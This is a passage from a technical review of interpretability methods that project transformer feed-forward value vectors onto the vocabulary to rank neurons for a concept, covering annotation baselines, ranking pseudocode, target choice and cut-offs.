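The main measure, the share of top tokens that belonged to some pattern, was 55.1% in WikiLM and 37% in GPT-2. It was substantial in every layer, ranging from 40% to 70% in WikiLM and from 20% to 65% in GPT-2. Because these are shares of tokens, they don't show how many neurons have a pattern. A share of 33% could mean that all the top tokens fit a pattern for one vector in three and none do for the rest, or that a third of the tokens fit a pattern for every vector. The average number of patterns per vector was 1.5 in WikiLM and 1.1 in GPT-2.

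The paper includes one fully annotated list, for a vector in layer 6 of WikiLM, which shows how much the annotations depend on judgement. The annotator assigned 24 of the 30 words to "positions/directions", including "front", "rear", "north" and "upstream", but also "before", "past" and "then", which fit only if the theme covers time as well as space. The annotator grouped "Name", "surname" and "name" as a second pattern, although the rules required four words. The annotator left out "hind", which would fit the first pattern well. The dictionary note supplied with the word described it as a kind of fish.

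Geva and colleagues argue that their figures underestimate the true number of concepts, because annotators saw the tokens without context, many tokens were rare words or fragments of words, and some themes, such as villages in Europe near rivers, require special knowledge. The "hind" example supports this argument. But the loose boundary of "positions/directions" suggests the figures could instead be too high, since a broad enough label can cover many unrelated words.

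### What the random vectors show

The 37% for GPT-2 means little without a baseline from meaningless lists, because people are good at finding patterns and the procedure required only four related tokens out of 30. Geva and colleagues therefore drew ten random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the real value vectors, and had their top tokens annotated too. They also annotated the summed outputs of whole feed-forward layers, ten per layer, to test whether splitting a layer into neurons makes it easier to interpret.

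| Source of the top 30 tokens | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 37% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 46% | 39.4% |
| Value vectors, without stop words | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Whole-layer outputs, without stop words | 11.8% | 19.7% |

Stop words are very common words such as "the" and "of"; the count here also includes punctuation.

Random vectors reached more than 40% of the real vectors' score in both models. In WikiLM, annotators found no semantic or syntactic patterns in the random lists, so names accounted for their entire 22.7% score. If names fill a fifth of a vocabulary, a random list of 30 words will contain about six of them, which is enough to count as a pattern. In GPT-2, semantic patterns covered 24.9% of the real vectors' tokens and 4% of the random vectors' tokens. Other patterns covered about 12% in both cases. A syntactic pattern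 in a GPT-2 neuron's list is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has a function, while a semantic pattern is much less likely to arise by chance.

The baseline uses only ten random vectors for each model, which yield 300 tokens. At about 0.5 patterns per vector, each model's figure depends on around five patterns. The comparison is also valid only if annotators look equally hard for patterns in both kinds of list. The paper does not report whether they knew which lists were random, or how often two annotators agreed about the same list.

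The choice of random vectors also matters, because they match the trained value vectors in overall size but not in how their entries vary together. Related tokens tend to have similar unembedding vectors, so any vector that points towards a group of them will produce a readable list. Trained value vectors might point towards such groups more often than random ones because they share a space with the unembedding vectors, whatever their function.

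The whole-layer outputs are a partial check on this, because they are sums of real value vectors. Without stop words, their lists were slightly less readable than those of random vectors, at 11.8% against 16% in GPT-2, so being made of trained weights is not enough to produce a theme. This comparison depends on excluding stop words, since GPT-2's layer outputs score 46% with them included, more than its value vectors. Stop words are often the correct next word, so a layer that promotes them may be predicting well even if readers learn little from its list.

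In 2021, the top tokens of value vectors in the lower half of WikiLM's layers almost never matched the next word, yet in 2022 annotators found themes in all the model's layers. Both findings can be true, since a vector's top tokens can share a theme without any of them being the next word. Geva and colleagues had suggested that lower layers might represent words differently from the output. The 2022 result makes it unlikely that the two representations are completely different, but it does not show that the themes in the lower layers affect the model's predictions.

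### Promotion or elimination

Neurons can make a token the model's top prediction by raising its logit or by lowering the logits of other tokens. In 2021, Geva and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation. When a feed-forward layer changed the top prediction, the new one was usually a third token, a compromise between the layer's output and the residual stream, and rarely the layer's own top token. They conjectured that the layer "vetoes" the current top prediction, which lets another candidate move up.

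In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues tested this by running WikiLM and a larger, 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 held-out Wikipedia passages and looking for two kinds of event. A saturation event occurs when a feed-forward layer moves the model's eventual prediction into first place, as when "dog" rises from third to first, and it stays there through the final layer. An elimination event occurs when a layer pushes the current leader down, as when "cow" falls from first place to fifth. For each passage, they took the layer where the leader fell furthest. There were 1,184 saturation and 1,909 elimination events in WikiLM, and 1,579 and 1,996 in GPT-2.

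For each event, they took the ten neurons with the largest contributions, measured by the absolute value of the coefficient times the length of the value vector. They then multiplied each neuron's coefficient by its static score for the token that rose or fell to get its effective score. The table gives the highest, average and lowest of the ten effective scores, averaged over all events.

| Model and event | Highest | Average | Lowest |
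|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM, saturation | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM, elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

Ten randomly chosen neurons from the same layers scored at most 0.2 in GPT-2 and 0.02 in WikiLM, so the strongest neurons account for unusually large changes.

Elimination events are more informative than saturation events, where high scores are unsurprising because a token has to gain on its rivals to take the lead. In elimination events, the token that loses the lead has an average score close to zero in both models, and its highest and lowest scores nearly balance. If layers worked by veto, its scores should be clearly negative. It seems to lose its place mostly because other tokens gain more. Geva and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers work mainly by promotion. They applied this idea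 to make GPT-2's text less toxic, by turning up ten neurons that favour harmless words.

The evidence is much stronger for GPT-2 than for WikiLM. In GPT-2, ten neurons with an average score of 1.3 together add 13 to the rising token's logit, before the final normalization, and only about 1 to the falling token's. In WikiLM both averages are nearly zero, so the evidence depends on the single highest score, 1.2 compared with 0.5. The ten neurons also typically account for only about 5% of a layer's total contribution by the same measure. The remaining 95%, spread over about 4,000 neurons, could push in either direction.

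A deeper problem is that the scores are not centred by subtracting the average change across all tokens. Raising one token's logit by 2 has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering all the others by 2, so whether a change counts as promotion or elimination depends on what is treated as zero. If the ten neurons in an elimination event add 1 to the average token's logit and 0 to the leading token's, the leading token's raw score is 0, but its centred score is −1 because it has fallen relative to the average. Centred scores would make the test more meaningful.

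The pattern also fails near the output. In the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM, some of the strongest neurons gave the leading token large negative scores. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to two small groups of similar value vectors, which make up 1.7% of the total in GPT-2 and 1.1% in WikiLM. One group, in the upper layers, promotes rare and unlikely tokens, and the other, spread over all layers, promotes common ones such as stop words. Both are active mostly when the input has at most three tokens or the next token is obvious, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. Geva and colleagues suggest that the vectors for unlikely tokens help preserve a prediction the model has already made. If so, the top tokens of these vectors are a poor guide to their function, because the tokens score highly without expressing a theme and the model hardly ever outputs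 them.

### Later tests of projected descriptions

Annotators in 2022 judged whether a list had a theme but didn't check whether the theme matched what the neuron does when the model runs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested for that match on a larger scale in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. Most of the units they tested were sparse autoencoder features, but they also included 2,560 ordinary feed-forward neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each layer.

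For each neuron, they applied the final layer normalization to the value vector and projected the result onto the vocabulary. They gave the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to GPT-4o mini, which wrote a one-sentence description. For comparison, they produced descriptions from the texts that activate the neuron most, the usual method. They produced a third set from the tokens whose logits changed most when they clamped the neuron, holding its coefficient at a high value.

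The researchers tested each description in two ways. In the input test, another language model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron according to the description and five unrelated ones. The description passed if the first five produced higher activation on average. In the output test, the researchers clamped the neuron at four values while Llama continued short openings such as "I think". They did the same with two random neurons, and a language model had to pick the set of texts that fitted the description.

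| Source of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Logit changes under clamping | 74.0% | 43.8% |

Guessing would give 33.3% on the output test and about 50% on the input test. Projection predicts a neuron's effect on text better than the texts that activate it do, and the gap of nearly nine points is well outside the margins of error of about two points. Clamping does no better than projection, although it requires running the model.

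The output score of 45.8% is modest. If the judge guessed among the three sets whenever it didn't recognize the right texts, it recognized them for about 19% of the neurons. The test probably accounts for part of the low score, because one neuron changes a 25-token text only slightly and stronger clamping made the model repeat itself. The descriptions also mixed the highest and lowest tokens without marking which ones the neuron promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the test fairly noisy. They also found that projection did worst in early layers and gradually improved in later ones.

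They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 autoencoder features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For another 23%, the projected tokens expressed a more general version of the concept in the activating texts. For a further 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together, as with a feature that responded to political events and milestones while its projected tokens concerned days, weeks and months. The remaining 13% showed no clear relation. These features were not feed-forward neurons, but with value vectors too, a theme in the output tokens may be accurate and still poorly describe the texts that activate the neuron.

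Ye and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features, but their evidence is less direct because they judged neurons by the texts that activated them, not by projection. One author read the ten most activating texts for each of 50 neurons from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, without knowing where each set came from, and found no clear pattern for 36 of them, compared with 35 of 50 autoencoder features. Neurons were thus about as readable as features, but most units of either kind were not readable. When a language model summarized a unit's activating texts and used the summary to predict the unit's activity on new texts, neurons scored 0.710 and autoencoder features 0.782. Neurons in a model with random weights scored 0.679, so most of the trained neurons' score again reflects something other than training.

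Ye and colleagues also studied value vectors directly. They compared the 9,216 value vectors in that layer with the output vectors of a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the feed-forward layer with only a few active units at a time. The closest transcoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9 for 527 value vectors (5.7%) and below 0.3 for 41%. In samples of 50, the annotator found a pattern in the activating texts of 23 closely matched units but only 9 unmatched neurons. The matched value vectors are the better candidates for units with a single function, since a second network learned nearly the same directions. The mismatch for the others is harder to interpret. The transcoder may have split a neuron with several functions into simpler parts, or it may have learned directions that the original layer does not use.

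## Running the ranking on a model

To rank a model's neurons by how much they promote a concept, a researcher chooses a token's unembedding vector, or another vector that stands for the concept, and takes its dot product with every value vector.

### The procedure

This pseudocode ranks the neurons of Llama-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, for the token " coffee". The `@` sign means matrix multiplication.

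```
E    = weights of lm_head                   # 32,000 x 4,096
gain = weights of the final normalization   # 4,096 numbers

C = (E - average row of E) * gain           # centred, gain included
t = C[id of " coffee"]                      # target direction

for layer in 0 ... 31:
    V      = transpose(weights of down_proj)    # 11,008 x 4,096
    dot    = V @ t
    cosine = dot / (row lengths of V * length of t)
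    store layer, neuron number, dot, cosine

sort all 352,256 entries by cosine

for each value vector v near the top or bottom:
    scores = C @ v                          # 32,000 scores
    print the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens
```

The first part of the program prepares the output vocabulary matrix, usually called `lm_head` in code. It centres the unembedding vectors to remove what a neuron adds equally to every logit, and multiplies the gain into them once, so the feed-forward output matrices stay unchanged.

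GPT-2's final normalization also subtracts the average of the state's entries. *Reader--Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) accounts for this by subtracting each value vector's average from its entries, then multiplying by the gain and projecting. Subtracting each row's average from the entries of that row in `C` instead gives the same dot products.

Llama-type models have two vocabulary matrices: an input matrix that turns tokens into starting vectors and an output matrix that produces logits. The ranking needs the output matrix because only that matrix produces the logits. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two by applying their input test to descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. Of their three models, only Llama-3.1-8B has two different matrices. Its descriptions passed 14% of the time with the output matrix and 12% with the input matrix, a gap well within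 the margin of error, so the comparison doesn't favor either one.

The loop then goes through the layers. PyTorch stores a linear layer's weights with one row per output, so `down_proj` has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns. Its columns are the value vectors, and transposing the matrix turns them into rows. Each dot product is one neuron's static score for " coffee". Storing the cosine similarity as well lets a researcher spot neurons that rank highly only because their value vectors are long.

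Sorting puts the strongest candidates at the two ends. In a gated model the bottom matters too, because coefficients can be strongly negative.

The last step is to read the token list of each leading neuron. The ranking compares neurons on one token, so it can't show whether that token stands out among the neuron's own scores. A neuron may rank fifth in the model for " coffee" and still give 200 unrelated tokens higher scores. The number of tokens to read is a matter of convention. Oh and colleagues list the 16 highest and 16 lowest, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues use 50 of each. Known glitch tokens are best left out of the lists. Avrahamy and colleagues mask them in their search for readable directions because the extreme lengths of those tokens' vectors bias the search towards them.

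Oh and colleagues also repeat the projection after removing the first one, four or eight singular directions of the output vocabulary matrix, which account for most of the total size of the unembedding vectors. If the average unembedding vector is long, the first direction lies close to it, and removing that direction has much the same effect as centring. Removing four or eight tests whether a theme depends on a few directions that thousands of tokens share. The resulting scores no longer describe the model's actual logits, so this works better as a check on a neuron's list than as the main ranking.

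### Choosing the target direction

Only one line of the pseudocode has to change to search for something other than a single token:

| Target | What replaces the line that sets `t` |
|---|---|
| Several spellings or words | The average of their rows of `C`, each first divided by its length |
| Contrast between two tokens | `C[first token] - C[second token]` |
| Trained probe | The probe's weights |

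The score for a single token is the easiest to interpret, because it relates directly to one logit. But the same concept can appear as several tokens. "Coffee" at the start of a line, " coffee" inside a sentence and "COFFEE" on a sign are different tokens with different unembedding vectors. The form with a leading space is normally the right one to start with, since the model predicts it after "a cup of". Looking up its ID in the vocabulary list is safest, because Llama tokenizers put a beginning-of-text marker in front of whatever they encode, and a program that takes the first ID returned will rank neurons for the marker.

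Averaging over all the spellings makes the result depend less on any single token. A value vector that promotes several spellings of a word is also better evidence of a concept than one that promotes a single spelling. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the example of a feature with high scores for both "Food" and "food", which researchers would interpret as encoding food. However, capital letters can add a second meaning, so a set that contains both " apple" and " Apple" will also pick up neurons that promote tokens related to technology companies.

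For a theme such as drinks, the set can contain different words. Averaging their vectors gives the same result as averaging their scores, so a high score for one word can make up for low scores on the others. Suppose neuron A scores 6 for " coffee" and 0 for " tea" and " soda", while neuron B scores 2 for all three. Both average 2, although only B promotes drinks in general. Ranking by the lowest or median score would put B first, but it requires a few more dot products per neuron.

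Someone also has to choose the words. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), a study of internal directions for concepts, automates this choice. For each concept, it collects the tokens that occur in texts expressing the concept but never in neutral texts, and gives each a weight of one. It builds a separate set for every tokenizer because models split words differently. This method requires no judgement about which words belong to the concept, but an incidental word missing from the neutral texts counts as much as a defining one. Reading the set before using it would catch the worst cases.

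The difference between a neuron's scores for two tokens suits narrow contrasts, such as singular and plural. It measures how much the neuron shifts the odds between the tokens, and the shared part of the tokens' vectors cancels. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) multiplies this difference by the neuron's coefficient to explain individual predictions. For example, after "William described this", one neuron raises the logit of "movie" relative to "movies". However, a high difference can come from raising the target or from lowering the other token. Scores of 3 and 0 give the same difference as scores of 0 and −3, though only the first pair favours the target.

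Averaging such differences over many word pairs gives a direction for the contrast. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) built directions this way and compared them with 1,000 differences between random tokens in four small models. It measured how much each direction concentrates in the high-variance directions of the model's vector space, where positive values mean concentration and negative values mean avoidance. Concept pairs averaged about 0.07 and random pairs about −0.10, so the contrasts have some structure that random pairs lack. Directions for the same concepts taken from the model's internal states had the opposite sign, reaching −0.277 in the final layer. Targets made from unembedding vectors and from internal states can therefore differ considerably for the same concept, and they may rank neurons differently.

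Internal states are still the natural source of a concept vector when no short list of words covers the concept, as with sarcasm or legal style. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these states, and its weights form a vector of the same length as the residual stream. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) ranked GPT-2 medium's value vectors using a probe for toxic text. *NEAT* (2025), a method for locating concept neurons, requires no training and instead averages the model's last-layer states over every token of some example texts. This average also contains whatever all texts have in common, so it would be sensible to subtract the average over neutral texts before ranking.

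If a probe was trained on the residual stream before the final normalization, its weights already apply to that stream, so the gain should be left out. A probe trained on the state after layer 20 cannot have picked up anything that neurons in layer 25 wrote, so a high score for a layer-25 neuron shows only that its output vector points in a similar direction to the probe's weights.

For an ordinary word, the spelling average is a good default because it stays close to the logits and requires few choices. A probe can cover more, but it also picks up anything else that distinguishes its training texts, including topic and style. Ranking the neurons again with a different target takes little extra work, and the neurons that rank high both times depend less on how the researcher defined the concept.

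### Words split into several tokens

Many words have no unembedding vector of their own because the tokenizer splits them into pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which may reach the model as "un", "h" and "appiness". The output vocabulary matrix has a row for each piece but none for the whole word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a study of how models assemble words from pieces, excludes such words because they have no single vector to compare with.

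One possible target is the first piece, "un". To write "unhappiness", the model has to predict "un" first, so a neuron that promotes the word at that point must raise "un" relative to other tokens. But "un" begins many other words, so the top-ranked neurons are likely to be ones that promote the prefix. The last piece, "appiness", is more distinctive, but the model predicts it only after the rest of the word, so neurons that promote it may just be completing a spelling.

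Kaplan and colleagues found that averaging the vectors of a word's pieces produces a poor vector for the whole word. They added multi-token words to Llama-2-7B's vocabulary as single tokens, so each word needed a new input vector and a new unembedding vector. One version averaged the vectors of the pieces. The other used the model's internal state at the word's last piece, taken from the earliest layer where the model could repeat the whole word from that state alone. A linear map, fitted on words that already had their own tokens, then converted this state into vocabulary vectors. Both versions received the same short additional training. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted the new token where an added word came next.

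| Text | Average of the pieces | Vector from the internal state |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 12.3% | 18.0% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 11.7% | 40.2% |

The two versions also differed in their input vectors, so the gap does not come from the unembedding vectors alone. The gap is still a good reason not to use the average of the pieces as a target. But the better vector requires running the model and fitting a map, and it exists only for words that the model assembles into one state. For 22.6% of the multi-token words that Kaplan and colleagues tried, the model could not repeat the word from any layer's state.

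For most searches, it is easier to use single-token words with a related meaning. "Happy", "sad" and "misery" would find neurons for the same area of meaning as "unhappiness", though they would not isolate it, and the token lists would then show how specific each neuron is. If that area is too broad, a probe can be trained on texts about the word instead. The problem is also smaller in newer models because more words have their own token. Llama 3.1 has 128,256 tokens, four times as many as Llama 2.

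### Computing cost

Scoring one value vector in Llama-2-7B against one vocabulary token takes 4,096 multiplications, so ranking all the model's value vectors for that token takes about 1.4 billion. That is about a fifth of the nearly seven billion needed to run the model on a single token of text, which takes roughly one multiplication per weight. Reading the output matrices from disk, about 2.9 GB at two bytes per number, usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

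Scoring every neuron against every token multiplies the work by 32,000, to about 46 trillion multiplications. A modern graphics card can do this in seconds, so the main constraint becomes storage. The full table of 11.3 billion scores takes about 22 GB at two bytes each. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has more neurons and a larger vocabulary, the table would take about 118 GB.

Few searches need the full table. A program can compute the scores for a few hundred neurons at a time and keep only the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens for each neuron. For Llama-2-7B that leaves about 35 million entries, which take about 140 MB at two bytes for each token's number and two for its score.

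Searching for texts that activate the neurons takes far more computation than projecting their output vectors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that projecting every unit in Gemma-2 2B's feed-forward layers takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, while finding the units' strongest activations in 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens takes 3.9 × 10¹⁶, about 140 times as many. The difference matters most for a first pass over all the neurons, since checking a shortlist on real text is feasible either way.

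### The output matrix and the up-projection

The original method, from Geva and colleagues, projects value vectors, which belong to the output matrix. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* likewise specifies a column of `W_out`. Some descriptions of the method instead use columns of the "up-projection" matrix, which the original does not use. Benz and colleagues explain that in layers without a gate, the columns of the down matrix are the values and those of the up matrix are the keys.

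In a gated layer, the up-projection holds *w*_in, one of a neuron's two input vectors. This vector helps set the neuron's coefficient, but the layer never adds it to the residual stream. Projecting it onto the vocabulary shows which tokens' directions have a large dot product with it, and therefore what the neuron responds to. The projection doesn't directly show which tokens the neuron promotes.

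This mistake is easy to miss because the program runs without an error and often prints readable lists. Counting a vector's entries doesn't reveal it, since input vectors and value vectors have the same length (4,096 entries in Llama-2-7B). The reliable check is to follow the computation and confirm that the matrix takes in the 11,008 coefficients and produces the 4,096 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream.

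The choice between input and value vectors matters because a neuron's often don't point the same way. Gerstner and Schütze measured this in 12 gated models. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about 25% of neurons had a value vector with a cosine similarity above 0.5, or below −0.5, to at least one of their two input vectors. For the rest, the input vectors are a poor guide to the output. One neuron in layer 29 of OLMo-7B responds when the model favours words like "today" and "nowadays", and then promotes "these", presumably as the start of "these days". Searching the input weights for "nowadays" could find this neuron, even though its value vector promotes a different word.

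A neuron's *w*_in and value vector may lie along nearly the same line but point in opposite directions. Gerstner and Schütze use "enrichment neurons" for those that add more of what they detect and "depletion neurons" for those that remove it. In all 12 models, the median cosine similarity between the two vectors was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last ones. Oh and colleagues found even more opposition in a 405-million-parameter model they trained with ungated GELU layers, where 83.2% of value vectors pointed more than 90 degrees away from the direction that activates their neuron, compared with about half before training. So for many neurons, a token that scores high on the input side may get a lower logit.

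Projecting the input weights is useful for finding what activates the neuron, rather than what it promotes. In a gated layer, the input weights include the gate vector as well as *w*_in. Gerstner and Schütze found that these two vectors are usually almost perpendicular yet often detect the same concept, which they call double checking. Two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). In double checking, the coefficient is strongly positive only if the state matches both input vectors, which makes detection more precise. Avrahamy and colleagues rely mainly on the gate vector for the input side because its activation is mostly positive, whereas *w*_in determines the sign of the coefficient.

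Output weights may be the better source for guessing what activates a unit. In a small comparison on 64 autoencoder features from Llama-3.1-8B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote descriptions from each feature's output vector and from its input vector. The output-based descriptions correctly predicted activating texts for 27% of the features, and the input-based ones for 14%. The margins of error overlap and autoencoder features are not neurons, so this is only weak evidence for output weights, but it gives no reason to prefer input weights.

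### The "dog" and "California" neurons

Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, describes the best-documented search of up-projection weights. Davies searched all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B (14,336 in each of 32 layers), multiplying each neuron's up-projection weights by the output vocabulary matrix and applying softmax to get a probability for every token. This took less than eight seconds on a single RTX A5000, a workstation graphics card.

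To rank neurons for a token, Davies divided the token's probability for each neuron by the average probability of that neuron's 100 most likely tokens. One passage uses "sum" where others use "average", but this changes every score by the same factor of 100, so the ranking stays the same. The division gives higher scores to neurons for which the token stands out. If a neuron's top 100 tokens are nearly equally likely, each scores about 1, while a token with almost all the probability scores close to 100. A raw dot product doesn't compare the token with the neuron's other tokens.

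However, the softmax makes the score depend on the length of the weight vector. Suppose a vector's value before the softmax is 0.2 for "dog" and 0 for every other token. "Dog" is then 1.22 times as likely as any other token. If the vector were ten times as long, "dog" would be 7.4 times as likely. Because rescaling a gated neuron can lengthen *w*_in without changing the neuron's output, part of Davies' score may reflect an arbitrary scale. Dividing each vector by its length before the softmax would remove this effect.

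For "dog", neuron 1,442 in layer 26 stood out clearly, and its list also included "puppy" and words for dog in other languages. For "California", neuron 313 in layer 32 stood out, and it also had high scores for Sacramento and LA. Davies counts layers from 1, so layer 32 is the last and has index 31 in most code.

Davies then clamped each neuron at values from −500 to 500 and measured the next-token probability. After "My favourite animal is", strongly positive values raised the probability of "dog" above 0.9, and strongly negative values reduced it to zero. The "California" neuron behaved the opposite way after "I live in", with strongly negative values raising the probability of "California" to nearly 1.

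The study does not explain the reversal, but a likely reason is that the neuron's input and value vectors differ. The projected weights show that the neuron responds to the "California" direction. If its value vector points away from "California", a positive coefficient lowers the token's logit and a negative one raises it. With a static score of −0.02, for example, a coefficient of −500 would add 10 to the logit before the final normalization. Neuron 313 would then be a depletion neuron. This would fit its place in the last layer, because Gerstner and Schütze found mostly negative similarities near the output in 12 models, including Llama-3.1-8B. This explanation is an inference from the two studies, and neither reports it.

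The gate is another possible explanation. If Davies clamped only the output of the up-projection, the model would still multiply it by the gate's output, which can be as low as about −0.28. A clamped value of −500 could then produce a positive coefficient of up to about 140, which would promote "California" if the value vector favours it. The dot product between column 313 of the last layer's down-projection and the unembedding vector of "California" would help to decide between the two explanations. A strongly negative result would support the first, and a strongly positive one the second.

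Davies also noticed that the curve for "California" is steep and sigmoid-shaped, and suggested that this is because the neuron is in the last layer. The formula for the direct effect supports this, since with no later layers to alter the result, the neuron's contribution to the logits is proportional to its coefficient, apart from the final normalization. If one token's logit rises in proportion to the coefficient while the others stay fixed, its probability after softmax follows a sigmoid curve. The "dog" neuron has six layers after it, so its effect is partly indirect.

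In the chat version of the model, Davies clamped the "dog" neuron at 145 and asked, "What is your favourite animal?" The model always answered with dogs, whereas without clamping it also named elephants, cats and sloths. Together with the next-token test, this is good evidence that the neuron can make the model more likely to mention dogs. It is weaker evidence for the search method, because Davies reports results for only a handful of neurons and gives no success rate for top-ranked neurons in general. A high up-projection score also did not predict the direction of the effect, since one high-scoring neuron made its token more likely when clamped to a positive value and another made its token less likely.

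The search did less well with rarer subjects. For "Dumbledore", it found a more general "wizard" neuron. When Davies clamped it and asked for a favourite character, the model talked about wizards but not about Dumbledore. "Sherlock Holmes" had its own dominant neuron. Davies suggests that the training data contained more Sherlock Holmes than Harry Potter, but did not test this. The way the tokenizer splits each name could also affect the result, since Davies designed the method for single-token concepts.

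Davies compared neurons' input vectors in the original model and its chat version and found that 75.4% had the same top token in both. A random match among 128,256 tokens would be extremely rare, so fine-tuning changed most of these vectors little. This is better evidence of the weights' stability than of the neurons' functions, because even a meaningless vector keeps its top token if it barely changes. The share could also differ for value vectors. A ranking from a base model is a reasonable first guess for its chat version, but repeating the calculation takes seconds.

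Davies' score, including the comparison with the top 100 tokens, would take no longer to compute for value vectors than for the up-projection's vectors, because the down-projection holds exactly as many numbers.

### Available tools

LM-Debugger lets users look up value vectors by keyword and intervene on them while the model runs. For each prompt, it shows the ten value vectors with the highest activations in each layer. Switching one off sets its coefficient to zero, and switching it on raises its coefficient to the largest in that layer. Benz and colleagues kept these functions in KnowledgeDebugger, a 2026 extension that adds methods for editing a model's factual knowledge. They demonstrated it mainly on GPT2-XL, with one example on Llama 3.1.

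Both tools let users explore individual neurons without writing code. But keyword search finds only value vectors that have the word among their indexed top tokens, so it misses a neuron that promotes the word strongly but promotes many others more. It also doesn't let users choose a target direction. The short program above is more flexible for producing a complete ranking.

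## Choosing a cut-off

A ranking orders the value vectors but doesn't show where promotion of a token begins. Static scores are continuous, and neither of the papers by Geva and colleagues sets a minimum score for promotion. The sign rule from their 2022 paper, which Lee and colleagues repeat, counts every effective score above zero as promotion. This rule selects far too many neurons. If centred scores are positive about half the time, roughly 176,000 of Llama-2-7B's 352,256 value vectors give " coffee" a higher score than the average token. A positive score also doesn't guarantee that the token's probability rises, since that depends on the other tokens and the text as well. Choosing a cut-off therefore means deciding how many neurons to examine and how many wrong ones to accept.

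### Scores in Llama-3.2-1B

The scores of a real model give some idea of where a cut-off could go. One way to summarize a neuron is its largest absolute dot product with any token in the vocabulary. These are six of the first 20 neurons in layer 13 of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, numbered from 0:

| Neuron | Largest absolute score | Tokens with the largest absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.312 | coming, Coming, Up |
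| 14 | 0.225 | det, Det, DET |
| 9 | 0.206 | St, st, -st |
| 13 | 0.087 | disconnected, connection, connect |
| 0 | 0.080 | hazi, unders, Lak |
| 2 | 0.057 | aph, appen, Essen |

Fifteen of the 20 neurons have a largest score between 0.057 and 0.107, and the other five have one between 0.161 and 0.312. Four of those five promote different spellings of one word or word fragment, and the fifth promotes word endings such as "es" and "ths". A cut-off of 0.15 would separate the two groups, but it would reject neuron 13, whose tokens clearly share a theme.

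Twenty neurons are a small sample. Across the whole layer, most neurons have low values and a long tail have high ones. The neurons with the strongest matches are mostly in the later layers, so a single cut-off for the whole model would select few neurons from the early layers. The values are absolute, so they don't distinguish a vector that points towards "coming" from one that points away from it.

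### Fixed numbers and fixed scores

The simplest rule is to keep a fixed number of top-ranked vectors. *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (2024) applied it to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, keeping the 100 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to a probe trained on true-or-false reasoning problems. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) kept up to 500 when searching for vectors that promote toxic language.

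Taking a fixed number of vectors, such as the top 100, makes the amount of work predictable and doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. But it returns 100 vectors even if only three, or none, promote the concept. It can also stop too early. When Duan and colleagues switched off all 500 vectors on their list, the models' output became only slightly less toxic, so the list did not contain everything that produces toxic text.

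Comparing lists made in different ways can show whether a ranking is stable. *Calibrating Reasoning* made one list for each of two sets of problems and found that some vectors appeared on both. Two unrelated lists of 100, each drawn from all 352,256 vectors in Llama-2-7B, would share 0.03 vectors on average, so even one shared vector would be notable. However, the overlap supports only the shared vectors. Some of the selected vectors favoured tokens with opposite meanings.

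Another rule keeps every vector whose score is above a fixed value. Unlike a rule that keeps a fixed number of vectors, it can return none. Geva and colleagues used such a rule in their 2022 experiments to find the small groups of neurons behind the extreme scores. They looked for effective scores beyond ±10 in GPT-2 but beyond ±5 in WikiLM, which shows that a fixed score does not transfer easily between models.

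Cosine similarity removes differences in length, but what counts as a high value still depends on the width of the residual stream. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) matched words to neurons by comparing word vectors with the neurons' input weights. It discarded words with a cosine similarity below 0.05, and kept those between 0.05 and 0.1 only if adding the word to a set of others raised the set's overall similarity to the neuron by more than 0.04. The paper calls these choices conservative.

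Without the extra condition, they would be lenient cut-offs for ranking neurons. Cosine similarities between a fixed vector and random directions in *d* dimensions have a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, which is 0.036 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.016 in Llama-2-7B. If all the value vectors pointed in random directions, the following numbers would pass:

| Cosine cut-off | Smallest GPT-2 (36,864 vectors) | Llama-2-7B (352,256 vectors) |
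|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 3,060 | about 240 |
| 0.10 | about 100 | fewer than 0.001 |

Allowing low values made sense in the paper because its method was meant to describe each neuron as a sum of several word vectors. A sum of 16 perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with each of them. A neuron can therefore be important for promoting many unrelated words without its output vector being very similar to any of theirs.

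### Standard deviations above the mean

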